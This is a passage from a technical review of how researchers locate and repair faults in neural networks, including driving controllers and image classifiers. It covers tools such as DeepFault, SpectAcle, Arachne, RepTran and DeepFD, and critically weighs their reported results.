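The changes were small, averaging about 5% of the largest possible change for the digits and less than 1% for the photographs. The table shows the percentage of altered images that the network still classified correctly when the researchers excited ten neurons. A low figure means exciting the neurons caused many errors.

| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D∗ | Random neurons |
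|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit network | 23 | 20 | 23 | 75 |
| Third digit network | 13 | 13 | 13 | 87 |
| First photograph network | 20 | 16 | 90 | 79 |

On the digits, exciting the suspicious neurons caused far more errors than exciting random ones. On the photographs, D∗ did no better than random selection. Ochiai's advantage nearly disappeared on the third photograph network, where accuracy was 88% after exciting the neurons it selected and 91% after exciting random ones.

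Part of the difference between the formulas comes from which layers their chosen neurons were in. On the third photograph network, D∗ mostly chose neurons in early layers and Tarantula chose later ones. Eniser and colleagues found that exciting neurons in later layers was more likely to cause errors, since those neurons have more influence on the final decision. They spread the random neurons across the layers much like the suspicious ones, which makes the comparison fairer. But the test still measures how easily a neuron can change the network's answer, and a neuron can be influential without being faulty.

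The researchers took the new errors as evidence that the suspicious neurons were insufficiently trained. However, the network had correctly classified every image before it was altered, so the test did not show what had caused the original errors. Raising the output of a neuron that responds correctly to wheels, for example, might make the network classify a photograph of a bird as a car, although nothing is wrong with the neuron. A more direct test would lower the suspicious neurons' output on the images the network originally misclassified and check whether it then classified those images correctly.

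### NP-SBFL: scoring pathways

DeepFault scores each neuron separately, so it does not take into account how a wrong value in one neuron affects neurons in later layers. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) therefore presents NP-SBFL, a method that scores pathways, which are chains of connected neurons through successive layers.

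Even a small network has too many pathways to score them all. The first digit network in the DeepFault study had five layers of 30 neurons, which gives 30⁵, or about 24 million, ways to pick one neuron from each layer. NP-SBFL reduces the number with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output. It starts with the output score for a class and divides that score among the neurons of the previous layer, then repeats the process back to the input:

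*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*x*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ) × *R*ₖ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j*, *x*ⱼ is its value, and *w*ⱼₖ is the weight that connects it to neuron *k* in the next layer. If neuron *k* has a relevance of 0.8 and receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons, those neurons get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. NP-SBFL builds pathways from the most relevant neurons and scores them with Tarantula, Ochiai or a third formula, Barinel.

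As in the DeepFault study, the researchers then altered images to activate the suspicious parts of the network. The main version of their method increases the activation of a pathway's neurons one layer at a time while keeping those in earlier layers active. With Tarantula, it achieved what they call a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai.

A third result makes it doubtful that pathways explain this advantage. When NP-SBFL used ordinary gradient ascent, which raises all the neurons together, its best rate was 60.61%, far below DeepFault's. Its lead therefore depended on a better way of altering images and does not show that it found the faults more accurately. The researchers also tried four other image collections, including German traffic signs, and describe the results as comparable to those of the earlier methods.

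### Driving controllers: activity over time

DeepFault cannot be used on a controller without changes, because it requires knowing whether each individual output was right. An image has a correct label, but a controller often has no single correct action at a given moment. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Whether it should accelerate now depends on what both cars do over the next few seconds.

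*Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Tactical, a tool that instead judges the whole drive. Tactical runs a set of simulated tests and checks each one against a formal requirement. One cruise-control requirement is that the car must always keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, and must keep its speed below a limit. In a failed test, Tactical considers only neuron activity from before the violation began, because later activity cannot have caused it.

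The tool also needs a definition of "active" that covers a period of time, and Lyu and colleagues compared eight:

| Definition | When a neuron counts as active |
|---|---|
| Instant | Its output exceeds a threshold at some moment |
| Instant top-k | Its output is among the *k* highest in its layer at some moment |
| Persistent | Its output stays above a threshold for a set interval |
| Persistent top-k | Its output stays among the *k* highest for a set interval |
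| Positive difference | Its output rises by more than a threshold within an interval |
| Negative difference | Its output falls by more than a threshold within an interval |
| Monotonic increase | Its output rises throughout an interval |
| Monotonic decrease | Its output falls throughout an interval |

The intervals lasted between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. Tactical counts the passed and failed tests in which each neuron was active and applies the usual formulas to the counts.

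Lyu and colleagues tested it on eight small neural controllers, two each for cruise control, an engine's fuel mixture, a water tank and a steam condenser. The controllers had between 15 and 60 hidden neurons and took a few numbers as input, such as speeds and distances, rather than images. They left out perception networks on the grounds that developers can test those separately from the rest of the system.

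Unlike in the DeepFault study, the locations of the faults were known, because the researchers introduced them. They began with controllers that passed all 100 tests for a requirement. They replaced one weight with a random value within the range of the network's existing weights, and kept the change if the controller then passed between 10% and 90% of the tests. They combined such changes to make controllers with two or three faults. Of the 3,504 faulty versions, they used 716 to choose settings and 2,788 for the main results. These changes were defects in learned weights, which a developer would have to correct, whereas the altered messages in the DVCA tests were only errors.

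Tactical's score is the average recall over lists of different lengths, from one neuron up to 20% of the network. Random selection should therefore score about 10%. The table gives the results for cruise control, averaged over seven suspiciousness formulas. "Positive difference" was the best definition overall, followed by "instant".

| Controller and requirement | Positive difference (%) | Instant (%) | Random (%) |
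|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1, safe distance and speed | 19.9 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| Controller 1, recovery within 5 seconds | 11.1 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| Controller 2, safe distance and speed | 24.3 | 20.8 | 10.0 |
| Controller 2, recovery within 5 seconds | 21.4 | 25.7 | 10.0 |

Tactical was clearly better than chance across thousands of faulty controllers, but even in the best case, its lists contained only about a quarter of the faulty neurons on average. For one of the steam-condenser controllers, "positive difference" did no better than random selection.

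A rise in a neuron's output was a better clue than a fall, and larger test sets gave better results. Lyu and colleagues also tried six controllers that had developed faults during ordinary training and passed only 53% to 89% of their tests. Nobody knew which neurons were responsible, so the researchers could judge the method only by repairing the neurons it identified.

### From neurons to weights

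A neuron in these controllers can have 15 or more incoming weights, so finding the right neuron does not finish the search. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpectAcle*, score each weight separately. A network uses all its weights in every calculation, so they needed another way to decide when a weight matters. They measured its forward impact, which is the absolute value of two factors multiplied together:

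- the weight's share of all the contributions that its neuron receives
- the change in the control decision for a small change in the neuron's output

If a weight supplies a quarter of its neuron's input and the second factor is 0.6, its forward impact is 0.15. SpectAcle treats a weight as active at a given moment if its forward impact is among the *k* highest in its layer.

SpectAcle counts moments rather than whole tests. The paper illustrates this with two weights and two tests, one passed and one failed, with each test planned to last four moments. In the passed test, weight 1 has the higher impact at three moments and weight 2 at one. The failed test breaks the requirement at the third moment, and weight 2 has the higher impact at all three. SpectAcle multiplies this count by 4/3 so that the shorter test counts as much as the longer one. Weight 2 then has *f* = 4, *F* = 4 and *p* = 1.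 The Jaccard formula, *f* / (*F* + *p*), gives weight 2 a score of 0.8 and weight 1 a score of zero.

A second version gives more weight to moments close to the violation, using a multiplier that rises from 0.08 at the start of the drive to 1 when the violation begins. This version did better in 63% of comparisons and worse in 32%, which suggests that the decisive mistakes often came late.

Lyu and colleagues planted one to five faulty weights in controllers for the same four kinds of system, making 6,067 faulty controllers. The controllers had 18 to 675 weights. The table shows the cruise-control results for the version of the method that emphasises late moments, with one of the better settings of *k*. The figures are averages over lists of up to 20% of the weights. "Wrongly flagged" is the percentage of weights in each list that were not faulty.

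| Controller and requirement | Recall (%) | Recall, random (%) | Wrongly flagged (%) | Wrongly flagged, random (%) | Lowest possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 weights, safe distance and speed | 20.9 | 10.0 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 74.8 |
| 200 weights, recovery within 5 seconds | 30.7 | 10.1 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 72.8 |
| 450 weights, safe distance and speed | 18.4 | 9.9 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 86.0 |
| 450 weights, recovery within 5 seconds | 14.9 | 10.1 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 85.0 |

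When at most five of 450 weights are faulty, even a perfect ranking would put at least 85 sound weights in a list of the top 20%, which has 90 entries. But SpectAcle's figures are much closer to those of random selection than to the lowest possible figures. It did better elsewhere, with a recall of about 61% on one steam-condenser controller.

The researchers also tested a simpler rule, similar to DeepFault's, which counts a weight as active whenever its forward impact is above zero. SpectAcle beat this rule overall, but not in every case. The simpler rule had a recall of 26.7% in the case shown in the last row of the table.

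The best formula also differed between studies. Tarantula was the best of seven in the Tactical study and the worst of five in the SpectAcle study, although both studies came from largely the same team and used the same four kinds of system. The best formula for SpectAcle was Kulczynski2, the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, which came fifth for Tactical. Researchers can compare formulas because they know which weights they changed, information that a developer with a real failure does not have.

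SpectAcle was fast enough at this scale. It took about nine minutes per faulty controller on average, and more than half of that time was spent running the 100 tests.

### Where the analogy with code breaks down

Developers can often say that a particular condition in a program is wrong. This is harder to say of a weight in a neural network, because its right value depends on all the other weights, and two training runs can produce networks that behave equally well with very different weights. "The faulty weight" has a clear meaning in the planted tests because an earlier version of the same network worked, but a network that learned from bad labels has no earlier working version. Eniser and colleagues acknowledge that finding a single defective neuron has "limited value" because a network's output combines the effects of many neurons, so DeepFault returns a group.

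The planted faults were also unusually concentrated. Lyu and colleagues kept a change to a single weight only if it made at least 10% of the tests fail, so each of those weights had a large effect. If annotators left half-hidden pedestrians unlabelled, training would probably spread the resulting fault over many weights, and no single weight might stand out.

Hashemifar and colleagues point out that a misclassification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because no network can guarantee perfect accuracy. A test may fail, for example, because the camera image is too dark to show the pedestrian. Different kinds of failure can also mask one another. The SpectAcle paper cites an extension of DeepFault by Duran and colleagues, who found that analysing several types of misclassification together could give worse results than analysing them separately.

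The formulas work especially poorly for missed objects, because the fault may be a neuron that fails to respond. Suppose a detector finds 950 pedestrians in a test set and misses 50, most of whom are wearing dark clothing at night. One neuron should respond to human outlines but responds too weakly to people in dark clothing. Another correctly responds to dark scenes.

| | Outline neuron (faulty) | Darkness neuron (sound) |
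|---|---|---|
| Active when the detector missed the pedestrian | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Active when the detector found the pedestrian | 900 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
| Tarantula | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Ochiai | 0.02 | 0.65 |

Both formulas would lead the developer to the darkness neuron, which is not faulty. The developer could also score each neuron for being inactive. The faulty outline neuron was inactive in 45 of the failed tests and 50 of the passed ones, so its scores for inactivity would equal the darkness neuron's scores for activity. The developer still could not tell from the counts alone which of the two needs correcting. To find out, they would have to change the neurons' outputs or weights and see whether the detector then found the missed pedestrians.

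### Weights that are sensitive to hardware errors

Some studies rank a network's weights for a different purpose, and their rankings can easily be mistaken for lists of suspected faults. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues asked which weights would be most dangerous if a memory error changed them. Cosmic radiation or a low operating voltage can cause such errors by flipping bits in the memory where the weights are normally stored.

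Both driving networks in the study are far larger than the controllers in the SpectAcle tests. Learning by Cheating, a research system, turns a camera image into five points for the car to follow and has about 21 million weights. The network in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models, has about 5.8 million weights. A SpectAcle list of 20% of OpenPilot's weights would have more than a million entries.

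Testing every possible error was out of the question, since flipping each bit of the larger network once would take about 681 million runs. Schmedding and colleagues therefore estimated the importance of each weight from recorded drives on real roads:

importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the network's performance. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 has an importance of 0.01. The researchers then flipped two bits in one weight at a time and ran each system on a curved road in CARLA. For OpenPilot, they counted a run as hazardous if the car followed another too closely or left its lane by more than a set distance.

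| Which weight they changed | Learning by Cheating: runs with a crash (%) | OpenPilot: runs with a hazard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A random weight | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| One of the 500 most important | 12 | 10.8 |
| One of the 50 most important | 14 | 22.7 |

OpenPilot rarely crashed, partly because it returns control to the driver when its safety checks detect a problem.

The ranking found weights that are dangerous to corrupt, and engineers could use it to decide which ones to protect. But the high-ranking weights were not faulty before the researchers changed them. The formula can even miss a faulty weight entirely. If training has wrongly left a weight at zero, its importance is zero, the lowest possible score, however much a different value would improve the network. SpectAcle's forward impact has the same limitation, because it also multiplies by the weight.

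To find a weight that a memory error has changed, engineers can compare the network in memory with the saved copy. Finding a badly trained weight requires a different search, because the saved copy contains the same wrong value.

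## Repair trials: whether correcting the suspected weights removes the failure

Activity counts could not distinguish the faulty outline neuron from the working darkness neuron. In a repair trial, researchers change a few suspected weights, leave the others alone and test the network again. If the failures disappear and almost everything else still works, the suspected weights were at least a workable place to make the repair.

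Nobody has to know in advance where the fault lies, so researchers can run such trials on mistakes that arose in ordinary training. They usually report two figures:

repair rate = (targeted mistakes that the changed network gets right) / (all targeted mistakes)

break rate = (previously correct cases that it now gets wrong) / (all previously correct cases)

The repair rate is the share of failures that a patch fixes, and the break rate is the share of previously correct cases that it spoils. When failures are rare, even a low break rate can cancel most of the gain. Suppose a detector finds 950 pedestrians and misses 50. A patch with a repair rate of 60% and a break rate of 3% finds 30 of the missed pedestrians but loses 28 or 29 of those the detector found before. Researchers also need to measure both rates on cases that the repair did not use because, as Shaw and colleagues warn, automated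 repairs can become too specialised to the tests and cause new faults elsewhere.

### How Arachne selects and changes weights

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) is a repair tool that several later studies build on. It starts with a set of misclassified images and a set of correctly classified ones, and gives every weight two scores. The gradient loss measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the network's error. The forward impact is the weight's contribution to the output, much as in SpectAcle.

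Arachne calculates both scores on the misclassified images and on an equal number of correctly classified ones, then combines the two values:

score = (value on misclassified images) / (1 + value on correctly classified images)

A weight therefore scores highest if it matters for the mistakes and little else. Arachne keeps each weight that no other weight beats on both scores, a set known as the Pareto front. It does not merge the two scores into one ranking, because a weight with a large impact is not necessarily responsible for the mistakes. If three weights have scores of (5, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2), Arachne keeps the first two and drops the third, which the second beats on both scores. Unlike SpectAcle, Arachne can therefore select a weight that training has wrongly left at zero, if its gradient loss is the highest of any weight.

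The tool then looks for better values by differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions:

1. Create 100 candidate patches, each a list of new values for the selected weights. Draw the values at random from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights in that layer.
2. For each candidate, pick three others, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and build a rival from *x*₁ + *F*(*x*₂ − *x*₃), where *F* is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The rival takes some of its values from this formula and keeps the rest from the candidate.
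3. Replace the candidate if the rival is at least as good.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, stopping early if the best patch has not changed for ten.

To compare patches, Arachne gives each image a score of 1 if the patched network classifies it correctly and 1/(1 + loss) if not, where the loss measures how wrong the answer is. The fitness of a patch is

(sum over previously correct images) + *α* × (sum over previously misclassified images)

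With the default *α* of 10, repairing one mistake can outweigh breaking several correct answers. If every wrong answer scores 0.4, a repair adds 6 points and a break subtracts 0.6, so the search would accept up to ten breaks for one repair.

### Comparisons with random weights and retraining

Sohn and colleagues first tested Arachne's selection step on planted faults. They added noise to one weight until the network's predictions changed on at least 0.1% of the test images, then checked how high Arachne ranked that weight. On average, Arachne ranked it above 99.5% of the other weights in two networks and above nearly all of them in a third. Random ordering ranked it above about 48%.

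These figures are less precise than they look. The smallest network, which classified pictures of clothing, had about 79,400 weights, so an average of 99.45% means that about 440 weights ranked above the altered one, while Arachne selected only about eight weights per repair in that network. The researchers also planted faults only in weights with an above-average influence on the output, which favours a gradient-based method.

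The next experiment used mistakes that the networks had made after ordinary training. In each of 30 runs, Arachne tried to repair a random tenth of the misclassifications on the test images. The table gives repair and break rates in per cent for weights selected by Arachne, by gradient loss alone and at random.

| Images | Arachne: repaired | Arachne: broken | Gradient: repaired | Gradient: broken | Random: repaired | Random: broken |
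|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10.8 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Clothing | 8.7 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| German traffic signs | 13.0 | 0.7 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The paper's text gives a break rate of 0.31% for the photographs, but the 3.1% in its table fits the reported net loss of 14 correct answers. Arachne's choice of weights was clearly better than chance on photographs and traffic signs, but on clothing, randomly chosen weights achieved more than half of Arachne's repair rate.

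Repairs worked much better when all the targeted mistakes were of one kind. The most common mistake on the photographs was classifying a cat as a dog. Arachne corrected 83% of these mistakes in the images used for the repair and 71% in images not used for it. For the most common confusion between traffic signs, it corrected 53% and 47%, but the 47% is based on only 17 images.

The cat repair raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points but lowered accuracy on dogs by 37, mainly by making the network more likely to classify images as cats. Sohn and colleagues describe patching as a shift in the network's internal priorities rather than as learning. In a car, a similar patch might detect more pedestrians but also misclassify more cyclists as pedestrians. A low overall break rate could hide this if cyclists were a small part of the test set.

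An early version of the study compared Arachne with further training on the same few images, using networks whose original training the researchers had deliberately stopped too soon. This version of Arachne changed only weights in the last layer and used a different search method. For the cat mistake, Arachne corrected an average of 106 test images and broke 98, while retraining corrected 549 and broke 452. Retraining improved overall accuracy more, but it disturbed many classes that had nothing to do with cats. Changing randomly chosen weights in the last layer repaired nothing.

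A later experiment retrained only the weights that Arachne had selected, and performance barely changed, even though differential evolution had repaired many mistakes by changing those same weights. A failed repair therefore does not rule out the suspected weights as the cause, because the search may have missed values that would work.

Sohn and colleagues also compared Arachne with Apricot, a repair tool that retrains the whole network. Across five networks and three kinds of mistake for each, Arachne corrected an average of 61.3% of the targeted mistakes on unseen images, and Apricot corrected 10.2%. Apricot took 9 to 86 times as long. But Arachne lowered test accuracy by up to 2.4 percentage points, while Apricot sometimes raised it.

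### Repairs for driving images and cruise control

A break rate counts every lost correct answer equally, although confusing two kinds of lorry is less dangerous than missing a pedestrian. For *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues obtained risk levels for different misclassifications from partners in the car industry. Their method, DistrRep, first searches for the best repair for each critical mistake separately. It then combines the repairs into one network, using the risk levels to set each mistake's importance.

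In one of the few repair trials on errors in driving perception, DistrRep was more effective than retraining and than repair methods that ignore risk. The trial used three networks and a set of driving images. Its results show that the patches are useful, but not that the selected weights were at fault. They would implicate those weights only if the same search did worse with randomly chosen ones.

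Selecting the weights only once may also limit the repair, because the weights that matter most can change as the search alters the network. *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), by the same group, therefore repeats the localisation during the search.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repair neural controllers in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They judge each candidate repair by whole simulated drives, as Tactical does. With Arachne's population of 100 and its limit of 100 rounds, a set of 100 tests would require about a million simulated drives, so they skip some tests to speed up the search. They report that the method repaired the controllers effectively.

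Such a trial checks the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which image classification cannot do, but it checks only what the requirement specifies. Lyu and colleagues' cruise-control requirement again sets a minimum gap and a maximum speed, here for a 50-second drive, but no minimum speed. A patch that made the controller brake too readily could therefore satisfy it without correcting the cause of the original violations.

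### Different weights, similar repairs

*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a successful repair identifies particular weights. The researchers repaired a vision transformer, a type of image network, which in this case had 12 similar blocks in sequence. They changed only weights in the feed-forward part of the last block, which has two layers and about 4.7 million weights in total. RepTran multiplies Arachne's two scores by a third score, which is high for neurons that are strongly active on the misclassified images and whose activity varies differently on those images than on correctly classified ones.

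The RepTran trial targeted 18 groups of mistakes on two collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and measured the results on unseen images. With 472 selected weights, RepTran repaired 74.7% of the mistakes on average and broke 1.5% of the correct answers. Changing 472 random weights repaired 8.3% and broke 0.2%. The original Arachne repaired 17.1%, but it selected only 11 weights on average.

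Even the low break rates mean that many correct answers became wrong. In its best case, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 mistakes and broke about 80 of 9,118 correct answers. In its worst case for side effects, where the network had often failed to recognise one class, it corrected about 12 of 13 mistakes and broke about 490 correct answers. The patch may also have corrected mistakes outside the targeted group, which neither rate includes.

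To compare the selection methods fairly, Ishimoto and colleagues made a version of Arachne that selects as many weights as RepTran. They combined the repair rate and the share of correct answers preserved into a harmonic mean, where 1 is perfect. The results for 472 weights were:

| Selection method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 0.914 | 0.814 |
| Arachne's scores | 0.908 | 0.811 |
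| Random | 0.141 | 0.189 |

Both methods beat random selection by a wide margin, so the choice of weights mattered, but they mostly chose different weights. Their median overlap across all settings was 0.13, measured as the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of 472 weights, that is about 109 shared weights and about 363 others on each list. A successful repair therefore does not prove that the selected weights were the faulty ones, since two largely different selections can both produce one.

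PRoViT, an earlier method for vision transformers, made good repairs without a list of suspected weights. It can adjust the whole feed-forward part. One version trains that part until the model classifies the targeted images correctly. Compared with RepTran, this version repaired 10% more mistakes on average, broke 20% more correct answers and took 84% less time. Another version, which trains briefly and then solves an optimisation problem, repaired 5% more mistakes and broke 20% fewer correct answers than RepTran, but took 51% longer. Selecting a few hundred weights therefore did not clearly improve the quality of the repair, even compared with fairly ordinary training.

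### Why a successful repair does not prove the cause

A network's answer depends on many weights at once, so there are usually many ways to correct it. If a missed pedestrian's score must rise by *δ* to exceed the detection threshold, a developer could change almost any single weight *w*ᵢ by approximately

Δ*w*ᵢ = *δ* / *g*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. The approximation holds for small changes and requires only that *g*ᵢ is not zero. Weights with large gradients need the smallest changes, which makes them convenient to repair whether or not training set them badly.

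A simplified version of the detector with the outline and darkness neurons multiplies the outline neuron's output by 1 and the darkness neuron's output by 0, adds the results and reports a pedestrian if the total exceeds 0.5. For a woman in dark clothing at night, the darkness neuron gives 0.8, but the outline neuron gives 0.4 instead of 0.9 because some of its incoming weights are wrong, so the detector misses her. The outline neuron correctly gives 0.35 for both a tree trunk at night and a postbox by day, while the darkness neuron gives 0.8 for the trunk and 0 for the postbox. Each change in the table makes the detector find the woman.

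| Change | Woman at night | Tree trunk at night | Postbox by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Missed | Correctly ignored | Correctly ignored |
| Correct the outline neuron's incoming weights | Found | Correctly ignored | Correctly ignored |
| Raise the outline multiplier from 1 to 1.5 | Found | False alarm | False alarm |
| Raise the darkness multiplier from 0 to 0.25 | Found | False alarm | Correctly ignored |
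| Lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 | Found | False alarm | False alarm |

If the developer tested only on the woman, all four repairs would look equally good. Adding the postbox exposes two of the wrong repairs, but changing the darkness multiplier still appears to work perfectly until the test includes a tree trunk at night. So a low break rate is evidence about the cause only if the test set contains the cases that a wrong repair would break. Comparison with random weights would not expose this wrong repair either, because the darkness multiplier would easily outperform most randomly chosen weights.

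Some methods repair a network without correcting any of its existing weights. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, describes one that adds small "patch networks" for the inputs on which the original network breaks a requirement, as well as methods that change one layer, several layers or only the output layer. When a patch network removes the failure, the fault cannot be in the patch, because the patch did not exist when the failure occurred.

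The fault may have started in the training data rather than the weights. Sohn and colleagues repaired a network that classified faces as male or female and made far more mistakes on women. They attributed the bias to the training photographs, only 22% of which showed women. Changing a few weights reduced the error rate for women from 13.2% to 11.5%, but the rate for men rose from less than 3% to 5.6%. The repair reduced the bias but left the data unchanged, so a new network trained on the same photographs would probably have the same bias.

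## Finding faults in the training program

The training program defines a network's layers and controls how training adjusts its weights. If a developer corrects the weights of a trained network but not the program, the next training run may produce the same fault. *DeepFD* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2022) argues that searching a trained network for suspicious neurons may be needlessly indirect when the fault is in the program. Developers can also act more easily on a faulty line of code than on a faulty neuron.

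Several settings in the program can be wrong:

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Loss function | How training measures the error that it tries to reduce |
| Optimiser | The rule for updating the weights |
| Learning rate | How far each update moves the weights |
| Activation function | How a neuron converts its summed input into an output |
| Epochs | How many times training goes through all the data |
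| Batch size | How many examples each update uses |

Faults in the training program are in hand-written code, but they affect a car only through the weights that the network learns. One wrong prediction reveals little about these faults, so most tools examine the whole training run.

### Watching for abnormal values

Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, add checks to the training run. After each batch of examples, their tool looks at three things:

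1. The average output of each layer, before and after the activation function.
2. The loss and the accuracy.
3. The average weight in each layer, and the average change that training makes to it.

The tool stops training if a value is infinite or undefined, if an average is zero in at least a quarter of the iterations, or if an average stays the same for 50 iterations. It also stops training if the loss stopped falling and the accuracy stopped rising long ago. It then reports where the problem appeared, for example in the weight updates of layer 2.

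The location that DeepLocalize reports may be only a symptom of the fault. In one program, the developer had chosen an unsuitable loss function and left out two activation functions. DeepLocalize reported an error in the weight updates of layer 2, and the developer would have had to work out that the loss function was responsible. In another program, the learning rate was 0.1 instead of 0.001, but the tool reported an error in the output of layer 2.

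DeepLocalize detected a fault in 34 of 40 faulty programs from GitHub and Stack Overflow, and located it in 21. The built-in checks in Keras, a library for building neural networks, together detected faults in 32 and located none. But when members of the same group retested DeepLocalize in 2023 on 44 programs, largely from the same sources, they credited it with only 7 correct diagnoses, probably because they had become stricter about what counted as one.

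### Classifying training runs: a small example

DeepFD learns from examples which patterns in a training run go with which fault. Cao and colleagues planted five common types of fault in hundreds of working programs: a wrong loss function, optimiser, learning rate or activation function, and too few epochs. They then used the resulting training runs to train three simple classifiers.

One of their examples is a network from Stack Overflow that should learn XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has four hidden neurons, one output and 17 weights. Its accuracy was stuck at about 50%, no better than guessing. The loss function and learning rate were unsuitable, and there were too few epochs. DeepFD examines such a program in four steps:

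1. It trains the network and records 20 quantities at regular intervals, such as the loss, the accuracy and how often the loss has risen.
2. It summarises each quantity with eight statistics, such as variance and skewness, which gives 160 numbers.
3. Each classifier uses these numbers to name any of the five fault types, and DeepFD combines all their answers.
4. It searches the program for the lines that set the suspect values.

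DeepFD correctly identified the lines for all three known faults, which were in the loss function, the learning rate and the number of epochs. It also flagged the activation functions, which were not among the known faults, so its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.75. After repairs, the network reached 100% accuracy. AutoTrainer, a tool that repairs training problems, found nothing wrong with the same program, and DeepLocalize reported an error in the third layer. UMLAUT, which combines fixed rules about the program with checks during training, gave five messages, but only one, a warning about the learning rate, was correct.

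Across 58 real faulty programs, DeepFD diagnosed 52% and located the faults in 42%. The best figures for earlier tools were 27% and 23%.

In *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults*, Wardat, Le and Dantas Cruz (2023) replaced the simple classifiers with Deep4Deep, a neural network that processes the training run as a sequence. They trained it on faulty versions of 30 networks from Kaggle, a data-science site. On planted faults of eight types, it had a precision of 87% and a recall of 79%. On the 44 real programs, it found only 25 of 65 faults, a recall of 38%. The planted faults were probably easier to find because the test programs, like the training programs, were variants of the same 30 networks.

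Deep4Deep also flagged all 44 real programs as faulty, but a tool that flagged every program would have done the same. Deep4Deep correctly diagnosed 24 programs, compared with 26 for DeepDiagnosis, a rule-based successor to DeepLocalize.

### FL4Deep: from data to deployment

A network can also fail because of how developers prepared its data or deployed it. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) presents FL4Deep, which covers these stages as well as training. It collects facts about the dataset, the network's settings and the software versions on the training and deployment computers. Three classifiers vote on possible faults in the training run. FL4Deep links this information in a graph, applies rules to infer faults and ranks them by how common each type was in earlier studies.

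The test used 100 scripts, made from 20 Stack Overflow programs and altered versions of them. For each type of fault, the table shows how many FL4Deep found and how many the best of four other tools found.

| Fault | Total | FL4Deep | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 19 | 16 | 8 (UMLAUT) |
| Mismatched software versions | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Loss function | 16 | 11 | 10 (DeepLocalize) |
| Too few epochs | 15 | 8 | 9 (DeepFD) |
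| Optimiser | 10 | 3 | 5 (DeepFD) |
| Activation function | 26 | 24 | 26 (UMLAUT) |

UMLAUT found every activation fault only because it reported one in all 100 scripts, which produced 74 false alarms.

The paper's introduction says that FL4Deep did better than the other tools in 83% of the 100 samples. This figure seems to mean five of the six fault types, the number the abstract gives for precision and recall, but the conclusion gives four. The difference may come from the fault type "too few epochs". The paper reports a recall of 62% for it, but its own count of 8 out of 15 gives 53%, which is below DeepFD's 60%.

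FL4Deep's perfect score on software versions is also unsurprising, since it only has to compare two lists to find a mismatch. That mismatch may not have caused the failure. When the researchers removed the facts collected without running the program, the number of faults found fell from 82 to 27. Removing the information from the training run reduced it only to 69, so FL4Deep mainly checks settings and versions.

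### An independent comparison

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim et al., 2024) tested four tools built by other groups: DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis, UMLAUT and Neuralint. Neuralint applies 23 rules to the program's structure without training the network. The study left out DeepLocalize because its messages do not correspond to specific faults.

Only nine of the 58 real programs from the DeepFD study were usable. In the others, the program did not match the original report, the fault did not show up, or the supposed repair did not help. The benchmark also included 13 faults that a tool called DeepCrime had planted in networks for recognising digits, classifying small photographs and sorting news articles. The planted cases had one fault each, and the real ones had 2.7 on average.

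| Tool | Recall, planted | Recall, real | Recall, all | Precision, all | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 278 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 9 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 41 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 14 |

These figures are well below those the tools' developers reported. Neuralint, for example, found 71% of the faults in its developers' own test. DeepFD's lead on real faults may also be partly due to the choice of programs, since its developers chose its five fault types by studying the same collection.

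DeepFD's analysis of the training run gave no visible advantage over guessing on these 22 programs. Always naming all five of DeepFD's fault types would give a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.25, both higher than DeepFD achieved. Even randomly picking as many types as DeepFD named for each program would give an average recall of about 0.37.

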